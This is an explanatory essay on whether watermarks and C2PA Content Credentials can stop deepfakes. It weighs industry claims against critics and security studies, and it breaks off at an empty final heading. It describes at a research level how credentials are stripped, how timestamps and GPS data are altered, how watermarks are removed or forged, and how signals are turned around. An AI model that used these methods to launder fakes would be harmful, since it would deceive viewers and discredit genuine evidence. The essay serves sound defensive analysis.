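# Will watermarks and C2PA Content Credentials solve the deepfake problem?

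## What was promised, and who said it would solve deepfakes?

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) that falsely appears to show real people or events. Since 2019 technology companies have offered two technical solutions to deepfakes, and since 2023 governments have backed them. A few promoters have said these solutions will solve the problem, but most have promised much less.

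One answer is a signed record of a file's origin. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes a set of statements about the file, called a manifest, and adds a digital signature, a number computed from the data and a secret key. Software called a validator can later check who signed the manifest and whether the protected data have changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the open standard for these records, which are known publicly as Content Credentials.

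The other answer is an invisible watermark, which OpenAI described to US Senator Mark Warner as "a subtle signal that is not apparent to the viewer or listener". The generator embeds the signal in the pixels or the sound, and a matching detector reads it back. This makes the watermark part of the picture or recording, unlike a manifest, which is attached as extra data.

Both techniques provide information about a file's provenance, meaning who or what made it, when, and how it changed. Provenance is different from authenticity, which is whether the content truthfully shows something that happened. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security study led from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), stresses that C2PA offers "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity". A camera can sign an accurate record of a staged scene, and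 an AI-generated illustration can carry a complete and truthful history. Provenance gives a viewer some grounds for deciding whom to believe, but it does not settle whether the event took place.

### From crediting photographers to certifying the news

On November 4, 2019, Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, launched the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with The New York Times Company and Twitter. The initiative was as much about crediting creators as about fakes. Adobe (2019) described an opt-in system that would let authors attach their names to work they chose to share, and showed a prototype inside Photoshop. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, called the task "a formidable challenge". The launch post, *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (Adobe, 2019), described attribution as "a critical part of the solution", which left room for other measures.

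Microsoft came to deepfakes through politics and news. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, watched deepfake videos of political leaders with the director of a major news organization, who asked what could be done. According to Horvitz's account of what followed (Microsoft, 2021), the research team set itself a "glass-to-glass" test of whether a system could certify that the viewer's screen showed what had reached the camera's lens, apart from the normal changes of editing and transmission. In 2020 Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times set up Project Origin to try the idea on news. A publisher would sign a short code computed from the video at publication, then record the code and signature in a ledger. The viewer's browser or video player would check the ledger and display whether the clip was certified. In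 July 2020 the Trusted News Initiative, a partnership of news and technology organizations, committed to the project, according to the EBU's *Trusted News Initiative steps up global fight against disinformation* (2020).

On the day Microsoft released a deepfake detector in September 2020, Burt and Horvitz wrote for the company in *New steps to combat disinformation* that it was "inevitable" that AI-made fakes would beat conventional detection. They thought a detector could be useful through the coming US election. In the longer run, they wanted stronger ways to certify genuine news and other media, because a certificate does not depend on spotting flaws that the next generator will remove.

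The CAI and Project Origin merged their technical work on February 22, 2021, when Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the secure photo-capture company Truepic founded C2PA. According to C2PA (2021), the new body would write a single open standard, while the two projects went on promoting adoption among their own communities.

### From genuine footage to AI output

Up to this point, the plan was mainly to benefit honest publishers. In April 2023, Rao told Fortune (2023) that keeping bad actors from spreading misinformation with these tools was an arms race and "frankly, insoluble". Adobe planned to help good actors prove they were truthful.

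Three months later, the White House took a different approach and asked the makers of AI to take on the burden. On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), promised watermarks or other technical tools "to ensure that users know when content is AI generated". The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits the companies to much less than ensuring that users know. They agreed to build "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated", using "robust provenance, watermarking, or both".

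The pledge covers only models more powerful than any then on the market, with DALL-E 2 as the benchmark for images, and only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark. Every generator already available to the public could therefore stay unmarked. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user, and the companies also promised tools for checking whether a file came from their own systems. In September 2023 a second set of pledges, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeated the wording on watermarks but compared each company's new models with its own best existing one, so a company was no longer exempt because its models were less powerful than its competitors'. Little of this detail reached the public. DW's *AI* (2023) reported an agreement to mark text as well as images, video and audio "as a means of tackling fake images",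 although the commitment on marking does not mention text.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised, among other things, to work on marking realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. In a letter to Warner about the accord, OpenAI said it was "experimenting" with tamper-resistant watermarks and had put one into Voice Engine, a voice model still in limited preview. It also had a classifier for recognizing images from its generator DALL·E 3, but the classifier was less reliable at telling them from other companies' AI images.

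By then the large AI developers were joining C2PA. Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* (September 2024) lists Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as new members of the steering committee, with Amazon the most recent. The camera makers Fujifilm, Sony, Canon, Nikon and Leica had joined C2PA or the CAI. The CAI's membership grew from over 1,000 in April 2023 to more than 3,700 in October 2024. Joining signals intent, but a company can sit on the committee for years before its products carry or display credentials.

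### Who said "solve"

The plainest claim that deepfakes can be solved came from Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember then running for Congress, who said on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast, "This is a solvable problem." Smith (2025) reported the remark in Fortune on December 27, in *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’*. Bores wanted most legitimate media to carry C2PA's cryptographic proof, much as banking sites use secure connections, so that people would be skeptical of any image without it.

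Bores also attached conditions that the headline left out. Creators have to attach the credential, so doing so must become the default. Some of the most damaging deepfakes are sexual images made without consent, including images of school-age girls, which do harm even when clearly labeled as fake. Laws against such uses remain vital. Under these conditions, "solvable" means something like "manageable where the harm depends on deceiving the viewer", which is a respectable position but different from the headline's.

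The industry's strongest language is about trust. In C2PA's founding announcement in 2021, Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, called provenance "the only viable, scalable long-term solution to restoring trust" in online media. In a C2PA statement later that year, the group's chair, Andrew Jenks, presented the draft standard as an effort "to protect people from fabricated and manipulated media". In a September 2024 post, Adobe cited survey figures on misinformation, including that 94 percent of consumers worried about its effect on the coming US election, and then wrote, "Fortunately, there is a solution!" Later in the post, it conceded that credentials are "only one part of the solution".

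Golaszewski and colleagues write that misleading promotional material and C2PA's advocates have "sometimes overstated what the technology delivers". They fear that policymakers will trust the signals too much, especially since their own tests found that the specifications do not meet their stated security goals. They cite a three-minute Adobe video from 2025 as an example of the promotional material. One video does not show how common the overstatement is, but a hurried reader could easily get the wrong idea from the September 2024 post.

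The modest statements are far more common, and many come from the people who built the system. "No single technology will solve the challenge," Burt and Horvitz wrote in 2020. "There are no easy answers," Horvitz wrote on the day C2PA was founded. Adobe said in *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) that credentials "are not a silver bullet" and asked for laws that would make platforms carry and display them. Paquin, of Microsoft, used the same phrase in *Where are you from* (2025) and compared a credential to a clothing label, which people can remove, leave off or fake. According to AUS AI Hub's *OpenAI takes steps to boost AI-generated content transparency*, OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that people "can still create deceptive content without this information (or can remove it)", but said they could not easily forge it.

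Claims about these tools have not grown bolder as adoption has spread. Young's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), from a Microsoft team under Horvitz, covers signed provenance, watermarks and fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's content and looked up in a database). Its main warning, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Research* (2026), is that no single technology reliably separates AI-generated media from authentic media, and that relying more heavily on any one of them could mislead the public. OpenAI concedes in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that "no single signal is perfect." In its July 2026 *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), C2PA claimed only that credentials "help people understand where a digital file came from". The strong claim that these tools would solve deepfakes came from a podcast interview and some marketing copy, and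 the engineers had mostly conceded already that they would not.

### The civil-liberties objection

Some critics reject even the modest version of the promise. Gillmor and Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argued in December 2024 that content authentication is futile and could do harm.

They argue that the scheme would do damage if it caught on and unsigned media came to look suspect. A newspaper editor might receive a video signed by an editing program that a teenager wrote at home. The editor could not know whether the teenager keeps the signing key safe, and so would end up trusting only tools from Adobe, Microsoft or Apple. A bystander who films police violence may want to hear the police account before revealing the footage, but if "trusted" editing happens only on a company's cloud service, the police may get the footage from the company first. People in poor neighborhoods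 and poor countries, without the newest phones, may find their evidence of abuse dismissed because it lacks a credential.

Gillmor and Stanley's case for futility is partly technical. A forger can extract a signing key from a camera, or play a fake video on a good monitor and film it with a camera that signs whatever it records. They think marking AI output works no better, because people can strip the marks, fake a photo by hand, or run their own generator that adds none. But they rely more on the claim that this is "a human problem". People judge a picture by who posted it, why, and whether anyone disputes it. Photoshop has existed for decades, yet newspapers still print photographs and courts still admit them. They expect that voters may fall for the first fake call from a president but will then adjust.

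A scheme can be both powerless and dangerous, as critics charge, because a credential could fail to stop a determined forger and still shut out a witness whose phone is too old to create one. The argument that people will adjust to deepfakes seems weaker to me. People who learn that any recording might be fake can adjust by disbelieving genuine ones, which would help a guilty politician.

The organizations behind the standard say they never set out to detect fakes. C2PA describes its aim as the "opt-in" adoption of provenance techniques. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*, a credential gives "a positive signal about the origin and history of an image" but no negative signal about authenticity. An image without one is like a cereal box without a nutrition label, which only leaves the shopper not knowing what is inside. This fairly answers the complaint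 that C2PA fails to catch deepfakes. It also undercuts Bores's plan, which works only if people treat a missing credential as a warning. Gillmor and Stanley fear that people will do exactly that.

### What the strong claim needs

For marks to solve deepfakes, five separate things have to be true:

1. The right people apply the marks. Either nearly every generator capable of a convincing deepfake marks its output, or nearly every honest camera and publisher signs, so that a missing credential means something.
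2. The marks survive uploading, compression, screenshots and deliberate attempts to remove them.
3. Nobody can forge them, whether by giving a fake the credential of a genuine photograph or by planting an AI watermark in a genuine recording.
4. Platforms show the marks, in a form that viewers notice and understand.
5. The mark changes what happens next. The viewer stops believing the fake, or the platform stops spreading it, or the person depicted escapes the harm.

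Success on one condition does not make up for failure on another. Suppose four in five generators applied a mark, four in five marks survived distribution, and platforms displayed four in five of those that remained. If those failures were independent, about half of all deepfakes would reach viewers with a label. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a person who means to deceive will look for a generator that adds no mark.

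The weaker claim, that the tools help, requires much less to be true. A broadcaster can show that a clip is its own without any cooperation from the people who make deepfakes, as long as its signature survives, others cannot forge it and viewers can check it.

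## What does a Content Credential prove, and how can it mislead?

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. As it saves the file, the camera writes statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. They can cover the camera's make and model, the time, the place and the kind of content. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by a public-interest research group, lists stock descriptions of the kind of content, such as "Digital capture sampled from real life" for a camera and "Pure algorithmic media" for an AI generator.

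The camera then computes a hash of the file, a short code that comes out completely different if even one bit of the file changes. It combines the hash with the assertions and signs them with its secret private key to make the manifest. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they also need to know whose key it is. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, in which an organization called a certificate authority vouches for the signer. Web browsers check that a bank's site belongs to the bank in much the same way.

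The journalist then crops the picture. This changes the data, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program adds a second manifest with a new hash, a note of the crop and a link to the first manifest, and signs it with its own key. Under C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, each edit adds to the record and leaves the earlier history in place. However, a reader who receives only the cropped picture can check the camera's signature on the first manifest but cannot recompute the first hash without the uncropped file. The reader has to rely on the editing program for the connection between the cropped picture and the original.

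When the picture reaches a reader, a validator recomputes the latest hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from an authority on its trust list. If all three checks pass, the reader learns that a particular signer made these statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the parts that the hash covers.

That is useful, but readers can easily infer too much from it. The signature does not prove that the statements are true, and it does not cover the caption, which may put the flood in the wrong city. Even the statement "Digital capture sampled from real life" is weak assurance, because someone can film a screen, as Gillmor and Stanley described.

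### Why removal is easy

The manifest is usually stored inside the file, next to the picture data. A screenshot copies what is on the display into a new file, without the manifest. Software that compresses or resizes a picture often removes the manifest too, as do many websites when someone uploads a file.

If a forger changes even one word in a manifest, the signature fails and the validator reports it, but deleting the whole manifest triggers no alarm. With no signature left to check, the file looks like any of the billions of pictures that never had a credential. C2PA acknowledges in its security documentation that the design offers no protection "against the complete removal of C2PA manifests from assets". Its remedy is the durable credential, which uses a watermark or fingerprint to find the lost manifest.

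An AI company can therefore sign everything its generator produces and still do little to stop a user who wants to deceive. The credential is more useful to someone who wants to keep it, such as a newspaper showing that a photograph is its own. That use depends on whether a credential that reaches the reader is trustworthy.

### The Nikon case

Golaszewski and colleagues investigated that question in the 2026 study quoted earlier on overstated promises. One team member works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, founded the forensics company Hacker Factor and has evaluated C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC (2026). The team examined version 2.2 of the specifications, a selection of validators and an early version of C2PA's product certification program. They also modeled the core protocols mathematically and searched the model for ways an attacker could break the security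 goals. They report that weaknesses remain in versions up to 2.4.

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA misses two stated security goals: detecting tampering with the credential and detecting tampering with the protected parts of the file. It also misses three more goals that they consider essential. They describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested", and base much of their verdict on what happens after somebody misuses a signing key. The certificate authority should then revoke (cancel) the certificate and validators should stop accepting it, but C2PA does not require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked.

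In 2021, Nikon became the first camera manufacturer to join both C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative. On August 27, 2025, it released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, a service mainly for media organizations. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture that came from another camera with no certificate. The feature was still in beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4 and suspended the service.

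Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the original, so he had not simply photographed a screen. Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued and that credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". As a result, photographers who had used the new feature honestly also lost their proof.

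PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension kept new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Validators kept accepting the pug image because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, the image failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available validator, to make the check standard, and said Nikon had done everything it could.

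Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues ran the image through two validators that C2PA had certified. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither result showed that the certificate had been revoked. Nikon's service was still switched off in August 2026, a year after its launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). That month, a security researcher showed that Android phones could also put valid credentials on fabricated images.

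The validators' behavior is more worrying than the flaw in one camera's beta software, which is unsurprising and provides little evidence about C2PA as a whole. Any large system of cameras will sometimes leak a key or sign something it should not. Revoking the affected certificates is the standard way to limit the damage, but a validator that doesn't check for revocation will keep reporting the forgery as valid.

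### Wrong dates, false places and expired records

An attacker can also change the date a credential shows without a stolen key or a faulty camera. A manifest can include a timestamp from an independent service, meant to show when the signer signed. The timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced a timestamp, and the validators displayed the altered date without a warning. This matters because an old photograph of a riot can mislead as well as a fake one if people believe it is from yesterday.

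Location has a similar problem. C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly so that a photographer can later delete sensitive details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position in this unprotected area. The researchers changed the position in a signed photograph without altering the picture or its signature, and a certified validator accepted the file and displayed the false location. A reader who sees a "valid" result next to a map location will naturally assume that the result covers the location as well as the picture.

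The validators also disagreed with one another, sometimes about whether an image came from AI. The researchers blame missing information in manifests, such as the version number, and rules that leave too many decisions to each developer. Certification did not prevent these disagreements, because C2PA relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine their source code.

Finally, some genuine records stopped passing validation. An image from a pilot program run by the Arizona Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attributed such failures partly to expired certificates. According to C2PA's security documentation, however, manifests can remain valid indefinitely after a certificate expires. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts one year expires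 too soon. A politician who wants to dismiss a genuine picture could also point to its failed validation.

The researchers want C2PA to require revocation checks, tie timestamps to the content, protect the whole file and have independent auditors test certified products. Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3, published in January 2026. In its own summary of that version, C2PA says only that it "updated how we validate data and detect tampering". The researchers say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns, and they advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. C2PA has since released version 2.5, in October 2026.

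That advice seems right when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the validator's result is the only evidence. A picture editor who can also phone the photographer and ask for the original file can treat the credential as one piece of evidence among several.

### What a credential reveals about the photographer

The details that make a photograph easier to believe can also help someone find the person who took it. A credential may contain the exact place and time, the device and, if the creator chooses, a verified name. Including these details is mostly harmless for a newspaper but could be dangerous for someone who films soldiers at a checkpoint.

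C2PA responds to privacy concerns by noting that credentials are voluntary and that its guidance for developers allows redaction, in which a later manifest removes statements from an earlier one. World Privacy Forum points out that some kinds of statement cannot be redacted, and that companies building C2PA into products may not follow its privacy guidance. Redacting a statement also doesn't remove it from existing copies. C2PA acknowledges the danger in its own study of possible harms, warning that use of the tools "may result in human rights violations".

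Leaving out the photographer's name may not be enough to keep them anonymous. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, published a report in 2026 on how governments could use credentials for surveillance. One concern is that a certificate specific to one device can connect all the pictures taken with it. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compared the report with the UMBC study and found that using a new certificate for every photograph only partly fixes this. The pictures can still share enough other detail, such as software versions and the order of edits, for someone to link them to one device. An anonymous picture of a police beating might then be linked to holiday photographs on the same person's public account, revealing who took it.

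Checking a credential can expose people too. If an investigator uploads a picture to a validator's website, the site's operator receives the whole file, the investigator's IP address and the time of the check. According to McCollum, the UMBC team also found that a validator running on the user's own device contacted a server once a minute while it was open. However, McCollum notes that credentials which stop working within a year make it harder to build a long-term profile of someone, so this security failure in C2PA also happens to protect photographers a little.

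Two of the weaknesses the UMBC study found began as privacy measures. C2PA made revocation checks optional because the only method it permits asks a server about a specific certificate, which reveals what the user is looking at. It left location data unprotected so that people could remove it. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that neither compromise was necessary, because a validator could download a full list of revoked certificates and search it privately, and extra signatures could allow redaction without leaving the data open to change.

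For now, a frightened witness is safest removing the whole credential, which is easy but leaves them with no proof.

### Apple's alternative

Apple chose not to build on C2PA when it introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple (2026) argued that C2PA attaches its record after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the result without the viewer knowing. It also objected that credentials can tie a picture to a device or a person. Apple has a commercial interest in its own system, but the Nikon case and the WITNESS report support both objections.

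A modern camera processes the sensor's data heavily before producing a picture. Most systems sign the finished picture, which gives malicious software time to substitute another one before signing. In Apple's opt-in mode, the sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system receives them. Each sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, compares the signed data to a film negative.

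The phone also records two times from Apple's timestamp service. It collects a signed time every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one as the earliest time the photograph could have been taken. After the shot, it requests another, which sets the latest possible time. If the phone collected a time at 2:00, took the picture at 2:07 and received the next time at 2:08, Apple can guarantee that the picture was taken between 2:00 and 2:08. The window would be wider if the phone had no connection. Both times go into the signed record, the kind of link that the UMBC team found missing in C2PA.

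Raw sensor data are not a viewable picture, so the photographer can choose to "develop" the negative. The phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers designed so that even Apple cannot see what they process. The servers check that the signature is genuine and that the sensor belongs to that phone, do the minimum processing needed and sign the resulting reference image. The photographer also keeps the ordinary photograph and can edit it freely, but anything erased from it remains visible in the reference image.

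Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two came from one phone. Apple's servers run an AI model that checks whether the raw data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. If a sensor's pictures drift too far from what Apple expects, Apple can still revoke all of them without naming the photographer. As with Nikon, the revocation would also cover any genuine pictures from that sensor.

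Gregory, who works at WITNESS and helped write C2PA's guiding principles, calls this the most reliable capture method so far. He also notes that Apple's paper does not say whether the fraud checks look for photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised the same problem when the design came out.

The developers also objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Nearly everything else about the system depends on Apple too. It makes the sensor, runs the servers, signs the picture and uses a private fraud model to decide which pictures to revoke. Outsiders can't test that model, although keeping it secret makes it harder to fool. For now, the mode works only with the main camera on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

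Sony, which co-chairs C2PA's steering committee, has tackled the screen problem within C2PA. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's system can check whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat display. The check covers only still photographs, not video, and it cannot detect a staged scene, because actors and film sets are also three-dimensional.

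## Can invisible watermarks be removed or forged, and does combining methods help?

An invisible watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive a screenshot, which removes the C2PA manifest. One of the most widely used is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023 and now adds to all of Google's AI-generated images.

SynthID for images consists of two neural networks that Google trained together. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image. The decoder gives any image a score, which is high if the mark seems to be present. During training, Google altered the images in many everyday ways and adjusted both networks so that the decoder could still tell marked images from unmarked ones. It also limited how much the encoder could change a picture's appearance. The mark can hold a payload, a string of bits that might identify the partner company whose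 system produced the image. Since the encoder works on finished images, Google can use one watermark for all its generators, including future ones.

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by late 2025. The Google team tested SynthID-O, the version it offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 ordinary edits, including crops, compression, filters and added text. With the decoder set to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of unmarked images, it detected 99.98 percent of the marked ones, or 99.72 percent with each edit at its most severe. The nearest competitor, a watermark from Meta, scored 90.62 and 83.37 percent. Google chose the edits and had trained its networks to withstand similar ones, so the test may overstate its lead, but the absolute figures are still impressive.

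OpenAI evidently thought combining methods helps, because it adopted its competitor's watermark. It announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 19, 2026) that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface would carry SynthID as well as Content Credentials. The credential holds more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July. Its help page warns that cropping, added noise, conversion to JPEG and screenshots can all make the signals harder to detect, though it gives no failure rates for images.

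People scrolling past an image can't see either signal. A visible mark needs no software, but on August 14, 2026, Google announced a setting that lets Gemini users turn off the visible watermark on images, videos and music they make. Android Authority (2026) reported that this had been one of users' ten most popular requests, and that SynthID and the C2PA data would stay in the files. The visible mark also stays in countries whose laws require it, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI Generated Media* (2026). The setting does little to weaken security, since even a novice can erase a visible mark or paste one onto a genuine photograph. But many harmless AI pictures will now reach viewers without a visible mark.

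### How many matching bits make a watermark

Detecting an invisible watermark is a matter of probability. A system simpler than SynthID might hide the same 48 bits in every image and report a watermark if at least 40 of them match. In an unmarked image, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, so about 24 will match on average. Of the roughly 281 trillion possible 48-bit patterns, about 465 million match in at least 40 places, so the system would wrongly report a watermark in about 1.7 of every million unmarked images.

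If someone alters a marked image until only 28 bits match, the detector misses it. Lowering the threshold to 28 would catch this image but would also flag about one in six unmarked ones.

The figure of 1.7 in a million covers only accidental matches. A forger who has learned the pattern can add it to a genuine photograph and match all 48 bits, so the detector will report a watermark with high confidence.

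Google avoids this kind of calculation because, as Gowal and colleagues point out, real bits don't behave like fair coins. It instead sets the threshold by running the decoder on large sets of marked and unmarked images. The decoder can also return no verdict when the score is unclear. Choosing a threshold is difficult at scale. A platform that scanned a billion genuine photographs at the 0.1 percent error rate in Google's test would wrongly flag a million of them. A stricter threshold would prevent most of those errors but miss more marked images.

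### Removing a mark on purpose

A watermark can survive ordinary edits much more easily than a deliberate attempt to remove it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker with realistic computing power can erase any watermark without noticeably spoiling the content. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and, when repeated many times, can lead to almost any other version of equal quality.

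If both conditions hold, the attacker can keep changing the image until it is effectively a random pick from all equally good images. A detector that rarely flags unmarked images will rarely flag a random pick, so the watermark is probably gone. The attacker does not need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the company used.

The second assumption is the most open to question, because for some kinds of content small changes might never lead far from the starting point. The theorem also doesn't show that an attack takes few resources. "Equally good" means that the final picture answers the original request as well as the first did, even if the two look different. This suits a forger who wants a picture of a senator taking a bribe, because any convincing version will do.

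In practice, attacks less general than the theorem allows have been enough to remove watermarks. In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, teams competed to remove invisible watermarks from images. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported a removal rate of 95.7 percent with negligible loss of image quality. In 2025, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported that even the most resistant watermark they attacked remained detectable in only 43 percent of images. Microsoft's January 2026 report (Young) cites another 2025 study that achieved near-perfect removal from speech recordings with minimal loss of quality. It also cites research from November 2025 in which image-editing models broke watermarks built to withstand conventional distortions.

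Google's published success rates for SynthID cover ordinary edits, so they do not contradict this. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

A common defence of watermarks is that they are useful even if a determined attacker can defeat them, because most people who share a picture aren't trying to. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They put a Meta watermark in 500 AI-generated images, then separately compressed, cropped and simulated a screenshot of each one. The watermark was still detectable in all 1,500 results. If the maker of a fake leaves the watermark in, it will probably still be there after thousands of people have shared the picture in good faith. But a careful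 forger will remove it before posting, and the promises about deepfakes were mostly about careful forgers.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, conclude that watermarks are better suited to measuring how common AI-generated content is than to identifying individual pieces of it. They compare this to testing wastewater for disease, which shows how far an infection has spread without diagnosing anybody. A music service could use watermarks to estimate how much of its catalog comes from AI, and a few missed songs would not ruin the estimate. This seems a sensible use of an imperfect signal, but it does not help a person who has to decide whether one video is real.

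### Planting a mark in a genuine file

Forgery may be more damaging than removal, because a forged watermark discredits real evidence by making it test as AI-generated. Young considers it difficult but not impossible to take a watermark from one file and insert it in another, and machine learning makes it easier. Nemecek and colleagues report that other researchers have already done this with watermarks made by open-source tools.

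Google's main defense is to make each mark depend on its image, so a mark copied to another image should not work. It also suggests checking suspicious images against a database of its own output, which would not contain a genuine photograph with a planted mark. Google can update the decoder whenever it learns of a new attack, but it can't change the marks in the billions of images already in circulation, so any weakness in those marks will remain.

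### Who should have the detector?

A watermark is of little use to people who can't check for it, but a public detector also helps attackers. They can alter an image, test it and try again until the mark disappears. They can also use the test results to learn how the detector works, which helps with forgery. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. Young advises companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before they open a detector to the public.

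A secret detector is harder to attack, but outsiders have to trust the company's results. A newspaper could not check a politician's claim that a video came from a particular generator, and independent researchers could not measure how often the detector is wrong. When Google published its SynthID figures, it offered verification only to trusted testers.

OpenAI's compromise is to let anyone upload a file to its checker but limit automated checks, though newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for higher limits. An attacker can still test altered images on such a service, but only slowly. The tool looks only for signals from OpenAI's own products, so it isn't meant to recognize a picture from Google's generator, although both companies use SynthID. OpenAI warns that a file may have come from its tools even if the checker finds nothing, because the mark may be too damaged to read.

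### Using the watermark to find a lost manifest

A durable credential combines a signed manifest with a watermark. When an AI company generates an image, it signs a manifest, attaches it to the file and keeps a copy in a database. It also embeds an identification number in the image as a watermark. If the manifest goes missing, a validator can read the number, fetch the stored copy and show it to the reader.

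A company can also use a fingerprint to find an image's record. Unlike the hash in a manifest, a fingerprint stays the same, or nearly the same, after small edits, so the company can store each image's fingerprint and look for a match later. The match depends only on the image's general appearance, so there is no mark to remove. However, two different images can have the same fingerprint, and false matches become more common as the database grows. Young therefore recommends fingerprints for investigators who can compare the pictures themselves, but does not think they can provide high confidence.

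The Microsoft team worked out what a validator could conclude if a company used all three methods. It assumed the company generated and signed the file in a secure cloud service and kept the databases linked. The manifest could be intact, mismatched or missing, and the watermark and fingerprint checks each had several possible outcomes. The team listed 60 combinations, of which 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed.

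In 16 of those 20, the file still had its own valid manifest, so the watermark and fingerprint added nothing. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint never produced a high-confidence result on its own. These are counts of possible outcomes and do not show how often each occurs. Young expects most files to yield no usable result until C2PA is more common.

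The need for a matching hash limits what durable credentials can do. If a website deletes the manifest but leaves the picture data unchanged, the watermark can restore the record with full confidence. If the website also compresses the picture, or somebody takes a screenshot, the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still lead to the right record, but the validator can't tell whether the change was harmless compression or a face swap. Young rates this result as low confidence and would generally keep it from the public, who might trust it too much. So in many of the everyday cases that durable credentials are supposed to repair, the recovered record serves as a lead for investigators.

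Even so, the report's main recommendation is to link a signed manifest with an invisible watermark, and this combination recovers some records that a manifest alone would lose. Young still expects advanced attackers, such as those working for a state, to be able to defeat all three methods, even in their best current form.

### Turning the signals around

Some attacks leave the watermark and the signature intact. In what Young calls a reversal attack, someone makes a genuine file look AI-made or an AI-made file look genuine.

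Suppose a photograph shows a minister accepting an envelope. An aide opens the photograph in an AI editing program and erases a speck of dust. The program adds its watermark and signs an accurate record that AI altered part of the picture. A simple checker then reports a sign of AI, and the minister's office passes the result to reporters. OpenAI cautions on its help page that a signal does not show how much of the content its tools generated or edited, but a reader who sees only the word "AI" has no way of knowing about this limit.

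Young proposes showing the original picture and marking the area that changed, so that readers can see the edit was trivial. This needs a full manifest, because a watermark that indicates only that AI was used can't show whether it removed a speck of dust or invented a minister.

In the opposite attack, a forger removes the marks from an AI-generated image and signs it as a photograph with a stolen camera certificate. If somebody has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date, Young expects a good validator to detect this. In the Nikon case, the certified validators failed to report the revocation.

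### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

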